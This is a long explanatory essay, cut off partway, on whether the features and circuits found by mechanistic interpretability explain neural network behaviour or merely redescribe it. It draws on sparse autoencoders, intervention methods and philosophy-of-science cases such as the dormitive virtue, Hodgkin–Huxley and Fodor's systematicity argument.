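# Do feature-level accounts of neural networks explain their behaviour or only redescribe it?

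## Features, circuits and the behaviour they are meant to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term in 2020 to distinguish this work from methods that only highlight which pixels mattered to an image classifier (Saphra and Wiegreffe, *Mechanistic?*, 2024). Much of the field now works with features, which are properties that a network represents internally, usually as directions in the space of its activations. Researchers name some features, state how they combine, and offer the result as an account of what the network does. Critics doubt that such accounts explain anything. This section outlines the network, the tools for finding features in it, and the behaviour to be explained.

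### From activations to features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. A common function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers an input produces along the way are called its activations. Researchers mostly think of a list of activations geometrically, as a vector, or point, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

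Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a starting vector, its embedding. The layers then add to that vector. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream:

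residual stream after layer k = embedding + all attention and MLP outputs up to layer k

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

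The obvious parts to look for in such a network are its neurons, the individual coordinates to which a layer applies its nonlinear function. Early studies of language models did tie single neurons to sentiment or syntax. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and a neuron that fires for both French text and baseball scores makes a poor building block for an explanation. So researchers turned to directions that cut across neurons. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a weighted sum:

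x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here x is the activation vector, each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, projecting x onto one of them gives approximately the strength of that feature.

A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap somewhat, which researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present on most inputs, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At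 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Examples small enough to work by hand show the errors that superposition can cause. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two on-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are on, because h is then zero, just as it is when neither is on. If each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 400. Three features fit into a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A readout with a ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it occurs alone. When two equally strong features occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel to zero.

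Superposition lets a network represent more features, but it causes errors when features occur in combination. This is a problem for explaining how networks handle combinations. The errors can be much smaller in a real model, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension and most features are absent from any given input.

It is still uncertain how much language models rely on superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating two perfectly separate features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, although the features do not overlap.

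The case against neurons has weakened too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right form, a set about as small as the one they found using learned features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller. Directions are still the usual unit, though, and most of the argument about feature accounts concerns them.

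### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Nobody knows a model's feature directions in advance. The standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into m coefficients, where m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

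The matrix E and the vectors b and c are learned. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of m learned directions, each weighted by its coefficient:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In the basic version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The penalty, whose weight λ the researcher picks, pushes most coefficients to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions must keep length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match, with no gain in sparsity. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size, which varies widely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses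 dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries trained on the same two models.

A dictionary entry is called a latent. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reserve "feature" for something the model operates on and "latent" for a direction the autoencoder learned. A latent may or may not match a feature. The literature often uses the two words interchangeably, which obscures quite a lot of the dispute.

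Latents have no labels at first, so researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a latent's coefficient is highest, and write down what those passages have in common. If the top passages are all about tennis, the latent becomes the "tennis" latent. Automated pipelines now do much of this work. The resulting label summarises when the latent is active, and researchers need separate tests to check whether it also describes what the latent does inside the model.

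### Circuits and interventions

A dictionary of features lists parts but does not show how they produce an answer. Transcoders help with one difficult part of the network, the nonlinear MLP block. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. Researchers can then follow the block's computation through a few active latents.

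A circuit is a part of the network's computation that, according to the researcher, produces a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are neurons, latents or larger components and whose connections are causal influences. Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for questions that mention a city and ask for the capital of its state. They found small groups of neurons that handle the intermediate step from city to state, as one would expect if the model looks up the state first and then the capital. A model could instead have memorised a capital for every city, and a circuit is supposed to show which method the model uses. Some circuits cover a whole set of test questions, while others, as Barez and colleagues note, trace the decision on a single prompt. A circuit traced on one prompt may not hold for another.

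A pattern in the activations might have no effect on the output. To find out whether it does, researchers change an activation and observe what happens to later activations or to the output. Most of these interventions use one of three methods.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation, either by setting an activation to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. Setting it to zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that no real input produces.

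Patching replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". If a researcher copies some activations from the singular run into the plural run and "is" becomes more likely than "are", those activations carry grammatical number, at least for this sentence.

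Steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction, or raises or lowers chosen units, while the model runs. Arora and colleagues steered the neurons for the intermediate step in the capital-city task, which changed the model's answer.

### Nine combined features or six separate ones

Feature accounts are meant to explain how a network correctly handles many combinations of familiar parts, including combinations that were not in its training data. Verb agreement is a simple example. A thousand nouns, a hundred phrases to put between noun and verb, and a hundred verbs make ten million sentences. No one could check them all, and a list of correct answers would not explain why they were correct. A feature account is attractive because a short list of parts and a few rules for combining them might cover all these sentences, as well as ones nobody has written yet.

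Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to show how a network can represent many combinations with fewer features. The objects in the example come in three colours and three shapes. A network could have one feature for each pair, such as "red circle" or "blue square", which takes 3 × 3 = 9 features. It could instead have separate features for colours and shapes, which takes 3 + 3 = 6, and represent a red circle by activating "red" and "circle" together. The saving is small here, but it grows with the number of attributes, because each new attribute multiplies the number of combined features and only adds to the number of separate ones. Six attributes with ten values each would take a million combined features or sixty separate ones.

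| Objects to represent | One feature per combination | Separate features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 9 features, 1 active per object | 6 features, 2 active per object |
| 6 attributes, 10 values each | 1,000,000 features, 1 active per object | 60 features, 6 active per object |

The number of entries active for each input also matters. Peng and colleagues distinguish the size of a dictionary from its description length, which is the largest number of entries that any one input needs. Separate features make the dictionary much smaller but slightly increase the description length.

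Which features a network has also affects how it should handle new cases. Suppose training included red triangles and blue squares but never a blue triangle. A network with combined features has had no chance to learn what to do with "blue triangle". A network with separate features has already learned "blue" from the squares and "triangle" from the red triangles, so it should cope if its later layers treat colour and shape independently. A list of features therefore does not predict what the network will do with a blue triangle unless we also know how the network uses those features.

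It is hard to tell from a network's activations which scheme it uses. Olah points out that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can accurately detect "red" in a network that has only the nine combined features, by adding up red circle, red square and red triangle. The network has no "red" feature, so a researcher who reported one would be describing a sum computed by the probe, not by the network.

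Combined features are also useful. They let a single later neuron respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles, which no weighted sum of separate colour and shape features can do. They also record which colour belongs to which object. In a network with separate features, a red circle and a blue square activate "red", "circle", "blue" and "square", but so do a blue circle and a red square. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Recording which property or role goes with which thing is called binding, and a plain sum of features leaves it out. A feature account that covers scenes with more than one object must include an explanation of how the network does it.

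Which features look economical also depends on the data. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word as long as the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes a similar problem in sparse autoencoders, where the sparsity penalty can favour one "red triangle" latent over separate "red" and "triangle" latents.

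In real models, the parts combine less neatly than in the example of the coloured shapes. Bolik and colleagues compared the latents active on a noun in a bare phrase with those active on the same noun with adjectives in front of it. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's latents, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. This is weaker evidence against separate features than it may seem, because in the middle layers roughly 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation, and the model may already have used them. But it does show that one cannot get the list of latents for a phrase by combining the lists for its words.

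Even a tidy list of features would not settle their effects on behaviour. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder adds its directions together, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) observes that later layers can make the effects of two latents reinforce or suppress each other. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a more basic worry in its essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Methods that decompose activations may find features that capture the statistical structure of the activations but miss the features that the model's own computations use. An account built on the wrong features could be short and readable, and could reconstruct the activations well, but it would only redescribe the behaviour if it left out whatever produces it.

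Does naming a network's features and stating how they combine explain why the network handles so many combinations correctly, or only restate that behaviour in new words?

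## What makes an account an explanation and not a redescription

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask him why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud. Philosophers have since used the phrase for answers that sound like explanations but only repeat the question. A feature-level account of a neural network could fail in the same way.

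### Opium's dormitive virtue

Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, sorts the objections into four groups. The most familiar is circularity. If "opium has a dormitive virtue" means only that opium reliably sends people to sleep, the answer states the same fact as the question, and a fact cannot explain itself. Charles Peirce, in a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), describes this as a grammatical trick in which the answer replaces a predicate ("puts people to sleep") with an abstract noun without changing the thought. Peirce presents this as something everyone is supposed to know, and adds that he believed it himself until a certain point in his work.

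The candidate might reply that the virtue is a real thing in the opium, beyond the pattern of people falling asleep. His answer is then no longer circular, but it is mysterious, because he can tell us only that this thing causes sleep. He also leaves out the causal detail. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which bind to opiate receptors in the brain and resemble peptides that the body makes. Knowing this would help a doctor who wanted to block the effect. The remaining objection is that the power is too specific. Nature may have a few basic powers, but a power to cause sleep is unlikely to be one of them. The seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche complained of people who gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying things and softening them.

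Naming a disposition can still be informative. Taylor's example is that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah did not. This answer is reasonable because it identifies the difference between the two women. Even the candidate's answer points to the opium rather than to the sleepers or the room.

Suppose a researcher says that a language model writes "are" after "The parents" because it has a plural feature. If "plural feature" is a name for whatever makes the model choose plural verbs, this is the same kind of answer as the candidate's. But she may mean a particular direction in the activations, which she found by comparing nouns and can measure before the model reaches the verb. Her claim could then turn out to be false, and other people would know where to look. She still hasn't explained how activity along that direction leads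 to "are".

### Hodgkin and Huxley's equation

An account can be far more precise than the candidate's and still not explain. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, takes his main case from the physiology of nerves. A nerve impulse is a brief swing in the voltage across a neuron's membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the electric current that crosses the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

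I = C dV/dt + G₁n⁴(V − V₁) + G₂m³h(V − V₂) + G₃(V − V₃)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by everything else. Each G is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for one of these currents, and V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the voltages at which the respective currents stop. The quantities n, m and h change with voltage and time and determine how easily potassium and sodium cross the membrane.

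One can derive the size, shape and speed of the impulse, among other things, from this equation, which won its inventors a Nobel Prize. Yet they denied that it explained the impulse. They had chosen n, m and h to fit the curves, and used two quantities for sodium only because that made the fitting easier than using one. They wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour just as well. Their colleague Kenneth Cole said that the model summarised thousands of experiments in "one neat tidy little package". Craver calls this a phenomenal model, which captures a system's inputs and outputs but nothing about what happens in between. Ptolemy's model of the planets is another example.

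Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a possible mechanism. Three particles in the membrane might all have to move into place before sodium can pass, and a fourth might block it. If each of the three is in place with probability m, the blocker is absent with probability h, and all four move independently, then sodium can pass with probability m³h, the term in their equation. Craver calls this a how-possibly model. It describes parts that would produce the effect if they existed, and in 1952 nobody had evidence that they did. Hodgkin and Huxley said that the equation's success was not evidence for the particles.

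The how-actually model came later, when Bertil Hille and others worked out that sodium and potassium pass through separate protein channels with gates that open and close. Some parts of the 1952 equation corresponded roughly to features of those channels, which Craver attributes to luck. That seems a little harsh, since a close fit to so many measurements is some reason to expect the fitted quantities to correspond to something real. But no one could have told from the fit alone which quantities did.

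Craver's remaining category is the sketch, an incomplete description of a real mechanism. Physiologists in 1952 already knew that the membrane's permeability changes and that ions then flow across it, and this partly explained the impulse. The gaps in a sketch are often covered by filler terms, words that stand for an activity nobody has yet described. "Channel" was one in the 1960s, when prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings would ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Craver's list of filler terms includes "encode", "represent", "inhibit" and "process", which are also common in interpretability. Such terms do no harm as long as everyone remembers that they mark a gap.

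Sketches and how-possibly models are both unfinished, but Povich (2015) points out in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that we improve a sketch by adding detail, whereas a how-possibly model may need testing but no change. The table applies the four categories to verb agreement.

| Kind of account | An example for verb agreement | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data summary | A formula that gives the probability of "are" for any sentence | Any information about the model's parts |
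| Sketch | "A plural feature on the noun influences the verb" | The steps behind "influences" |
| How-possibly | A full set of steps that would produce the right verb | Evidence that the model takes those steps |
| How-actually | The same steps, confirmed by interventions on the model | Finer detail, if someone needs it |

### Woodward's test and compression

Craver argues that explanations are more useful for control than summaries that predict just as well. He relies on a test from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must let us work out what would have happened had things been different, including what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down does not cause one. Similarly, a probe might accurately read grammatical number from activations that no later layer uses, so changing those activations would not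 change the verb the model produces.

Woodward's test excludes such correlations, but some accounts pass it without explaining what one wanted to know. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, give the example of Anna, who warms a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. If the pressure stays the same, raising the absolute temperature by 10 per cent raises the volume by 10 per cent. So we can use the law to work out what would have happened had Anna used less heat, and it helps explain why the balloon popped. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states more exactly that they do. An explanation of that would have to describe the gas's molecules.

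Siegel and Craver conclude that there are two kinds of explanation to ask for. An etiological explanation looks back to earlier causes, as with the hairdryer, and a constitutive one looks inside the system to its parts and their organisation. They accept Woodward's test for both, and add that a constitutive explanation must reveal at least something about the parts. (Daniel Weiskopf, whom Povich criticises, thinks that some psychological models explain without describing a mechanism.)

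If a researcher in a steering experiment pushes the activations along the plural direction and "is" changes to "are", she has explained why that run ended in "are", but not why the direction has that effect. Even if we had a table of the model's answers to every possible sentence, and could correctly predict the effect of any change to a sentence, the table would contain no information about how the model works.

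Such a table would at least be very long, which suggests another criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold in *Evaluating Explanations* that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. This criterion suits combinatorial behaviour well, since a short list of parts and rules can cover ten million sentences. It also fits the common idea that explaining means unifying, or showing that many separate facts follow from a few.

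But compression does not guarantee explanation either. In the nineteenth century Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off:

λ = 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4)

Balmer's formula gives wavelengths of about 6,562, 4,861 and 4,340 ångströms for n = 3, 4 and 5, which match lines in hydrogen's visible spectrum. The formula compresses these data very well but, as Craver notes, does not explain why the lines are where they are. Similarly, sparse autoencoders are trained to produce short descriptions of a network's activations, which may not explain those activations.

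### Why all four sentences occur

The examples of opium and nerve impulses each concern a single effect. An explanation of combinatorial behaviour has to meet a further requirement, which comes from a dispute about human thought. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity, and they wanted a theory of the mind to explain why people never have one of these abilities without the other. They were arguing against connectionism, the view that the mind is fundamentally a neural network and does not work on symbols.

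If thoughts are built from symbols, systematicity follows almost automatically, because the thought that John loves Mary contains parts for John, loving and Mary, and the same parts make the thought that Mary loves John. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, compares two imaginary minds that can each think exactly four thoughts: John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John and Mary loves Mary. One builds them from three parts. The other has four unrelated symbols, ◆, ♥, ♣ and ♠, one for each thought. If the first mind lost its part for Mary, it would lose both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". In the second mind, losing ♥ would not affect ♣, and it has both symbols only by coincidence.

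*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the difference between explanation and redescription with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Suppose we find a group of minds that all speak it. The simplest way to store such a language is probably a list, and a mind with the list would never make a mistake. But a list could as easily have three entries, or five, so it doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and no others. Analysing the sentences into two terms and a relation does explain this, because either term can stand on either side of R, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 sentences.

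A connectionist can always add the hypothesis that human brains are networks wired so that they can represent aRb if and only if they can represent bRa. Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin replied that one could equally well wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated thought, zSq. The pattern follows from the added hypothesis, since connectionism itself also allows networks that lack it.

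Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, compared this argument with similar ones from the history of science. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, describe his astronomical example. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this by assuming that the large circles carrying the two planets turn in step with the Sun, but nothing else in his model requires that assumption. Copernicus's model doesn't need it, because both planets travel round the Sun inside the Earth's orbit and so can never appear opposite the Sun. Aizawa concludes that an account can entail a pattern without explaining it. In *The Systematicity of Inference*, Aizawa (2003) defends this against Robert Hadley, who thought that both sides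 explain systematicity because both can entail it with suitable additions.

Aizawa also turned the argument against Fodor and Pylyshyn. As Eponon and colleagues recount, he imagined a machine that builds sentences from symbols for John, Mary, Jane and some verbs. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. Combining parts is therefore not enough to make a system systematic, and someone who explains systematicity by symbols needs an added hypothesis too.

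Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that one can contrive such a system. They reply that the simplest rule permits every combination of terms, and that blocking some combinations requires sorting the terms into classes and writing a more complicated rule. This is a fair answer, but it turns a difference in kind into a difference in complexity, so the argument then depends on how one measures simplicity.

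### The standard applied to one network

These requirements may seem too strict for an account of one trained network, and Aizawa himself found in 1997 that the systematicity argument sets a very high standard. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why all minds of a certain kind are systematic, whereas someone studying a particular language model usually wants to know how that model gets its answers. If the model contains a list, the correct account describes a list, and that shouldn't count against the account. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that speakers of their small language may well store it as a list. In Siegel and Craver's terms, how a network now produces all four sentences is a constitutive question, while why it came to have them is partly an etiological question about its training.

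Ptolemy's assumption was ad hoc because his only reason for it was the observation he needed to accommodate. Similarly, an interpretability researcher may say that a network's later layers treat colour and shape independently. If she inferred this only from the network's correct answers, she has only redescribed them. Unlike Ptolemy, however, she can check her claim by examining the layers themselves. If they do work that way, she may use this fact about the network in an explanation, even though other networks are built differently.

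An old argument against connectionism loses its force here for a similar reason. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin 2009) presents connectionists with a dilemma. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building symbols out of neurons, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory. Interpretability research does not need to offer an alternative. If a network turned out to contain separate representations of John, Mary and loving, with a rule for combining them, finding them would be a success for interpretability.

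A more modest version of the demand survives these objections, and one can test it on a single network. Aizawa's two minds have the same four thoughts, but one can tell them apart by damaging them. Removing the part for Mary from the first mind eliminates three of the four thoughts, leaving only "John loves John". The second mind has no part for Mary, and removing one of its symbols eliminates only one thought. An account that explains why a network handles a family of combinations should therefore predict which combinations fail together when someone interferes with a part. This applies Woodward's test to the whole family at once.

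### Two sets of criteria for interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria specifically for mechanistic interpretability. They require an explanation to be about the network itself (not, say, the method that picks words from its output), refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and yield predictions that could fail. These conditions exclude Balmer's formula and Molière's candidate. A complete record of every multiplication in the network would meet all four, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank the remaining accounts by explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, giving most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data the researcher did not have when forming the account) and being hard to vary.

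The last of these comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An account is hard to vary if small changes to it make it worse. More exactly, it must be at a local maximum of

log P(data | account) − complexity of the account

This penalises additions like Ptolemy's unless they improve the fit by more than they add in complexity. But a local maximum only has to beat accounts that differ slightly from it. Changing the 4 in Balmer's formula to a 5 moves the first line from 6,562 to 8,203 ångströms, so the formula is very hard to vary. Hodgkin and Huxley worried about equations of a quite different form, which a comparison with small edits would never include.

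Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how far an account ties observations together:

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | account) / (P(x₁ | account) × … × P(xₙ | account))]

The four-sentence language shows how the formula works. Suppose one account treats each sentence separately and gives a speaker an even chance of having it. The probability of having all four is then 1/16, which is also the product of the separate probabilities, so the score is zero. On another account, speakers have either all four sentences or none, with even chances. Each sentence still has probability 1/2, but the probability of having all four is now also 1/2, which is eight times the product, so the score is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The formula therefore gives higher scores to accounts on which speakers tend to have the sentences together. However, it gives the same 3 bits to an account that simply stipulates "all or none", and Aizawa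 objected to that kind of stipulation.

Current methods have these virtues to different degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some latents help a sparse autoencoder reconstruct activations but have little effect on the model's output. Such latents are in effect free parameters, and researchers can also enlarge the dictionary without much justification. Circuits give more causal detail, but researchers mostly study them one at a time and rarely show how the same parts serve several tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

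Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate most highly a method called compact proofs, in which researchers use an account of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input gives a very tight bound, but it takes an enormous amount of computation and amounts to listing the network's answers. If the account captures real structure in the network, it should allow a much shorter proof of a bound nearly as tight. The length of the proof therefore measures how much the account adds to a list of answers. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi know of no way to get informative results from the method on much larger models.

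Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, instead ask what researchers can justifiably conclude from each kind of result, drawing on mistakes neuroscientists have already made. They propose five steps and give a general warning that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it.

To explain a network's behaviour, researchers would first treat their choice of unit of analysis as a hypothesis, because someone who looks for features will find them whether or not the behaviour is organised around them. They would then separate information an observer can decode from information the system uses. For instance, an object's category can be decoded from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

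An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The immediate effect came from the disturbance to other circuits, so it was poor evidence of what the region itself does. The same problem arises in language models, because later components can partly compensate when researchers ablate an attention head. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what operation a part performs, and to derive from that which quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

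Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse prepares a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain hold the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Evidently each half can keep the plan and restore it to the other, which no study of one half alone would have revealed. The last step is to repeat the analysis under other conditions, or on other networks, and see what stays constant. Depending on the result, the researcher may go back and choose a different unit.

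These steps make it easier to see how far a given experiment gets, though they set no threshold for success. Neither proposal deals with combinations in particular. For feature accounts of combinatorial behaviour, the demands come down to five questions:

- Are the parts the model's own? A latent might only summarise the data or the activations.
- Do the joint effects of the parts follow from the account? If every combination needs its own measurement, the account is turning back into a list.
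- Does the account match the computation that the model performs? A how-possibly model can give all the right answers by the wrong route.
- Does the evidence rule out rival accounts? Hodgkin and Huxley knew that theirs did not.
- Does the account predict what the model will do with new combinations, including the ones it will get wrong?

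## The case that features and circuits explain

Some researchers hold that a network that performs well on new inputs contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that interpretability can extract it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the Explanatory View in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Others are also confident that interpretability can explain networks, but base this on particular circuits or on an exact test of whether a network follows a given algorithm.

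### Explanations inside networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts from regularities in the world, which often let us describe observations far more briefly than by listing them. For example, an equation and a starting position give a pendulum's position at every later moment. A network generalises, or does well on inputs it has not seen, to the extent that it has learned such regularities. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise their answers but never generalise, because the data has no regularities to learn. So a network that generalises must have internal structure that captures some regularities and uses them to compute answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of this structure the network's ur-explanation.

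If there is an ur-explanation, an account may or may not match it. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful on a given set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's. A how-possibly model can be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

Nobody can check an explanation directly against the ur-explanation, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. They apply it first to networks, whose success on new data would be miraculous if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Then they apply it to the researcher's account of a network. If the account correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions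 confirm that the network uses them, it would be a strange coincidence for the account to be badly wrong.

The second application seems sound within its limits. Hodgkin and Huxley declined to draw a similar inference, but they had predicted only the current across the whole membrane and had no measurements of its parts. An account that predicts every intermediate step has passed a much harder test, though few accounts of large models come close to doing so.

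Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about real things), causal-mechanistic (step by step) and falsifiable. An account can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk gives a chain of causes, but the aether does not exist. Saying that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms refers to real things but leaves out the steps.

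Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty heuristics, and that the ur-explanation of such a network would describe the memorising or the heuristics. It is therefore fairly safe to say that every network has an ur-explanation, since every network computes its answers somehow. They call the bolder claim that people could understand it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they present it as a conjecture that the field needs, without arguing that it is true.

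### Curves, sums and Othello boards

The case for studying features and circuits began with image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They compared these with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims but have rejected the third, that cells form much as crystals do.

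Olah and colleagues' main example is a family of neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. These neurons fire for curves in photographs and in artificial images, but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. If a curve is gradually rotated, one detector stops firing as the next starts. This evidence alone would only justify labelling the neurons "curve detectors". But they also examined the weights into a curve detector from simpler line and curve detectors, and found strong positive weights laid out in the shape of the curve. Later features for circles and spirals use the detectors' output. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

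The handmade version shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves, and the trained weights are evidence that the network takes those steps. Some doubt remains because the researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights and could not rule out a rare second cause of firing.

A circuit for curves explains one feature. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give a better example for combinatorial behaviour in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they argue that a circuit can replace many memorised facts with one principle. They rely on an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap round at 113, as hours do at 12, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on only some of them. It soon got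 all of those right and most of the others wrong, as one would expect from memorisation. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles on a circle. It represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns, and does the same for b. It then combines them using school trigonometry, such as

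cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Each possible answer c receives a score that is roughly

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

When c is the correct answer, every cosine in the sum is 1. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, so the network uses five values of k. Larger values separate neighbours better but also give high scores to some distant wrong answers. Those wrong answers differ from one k to another, so only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

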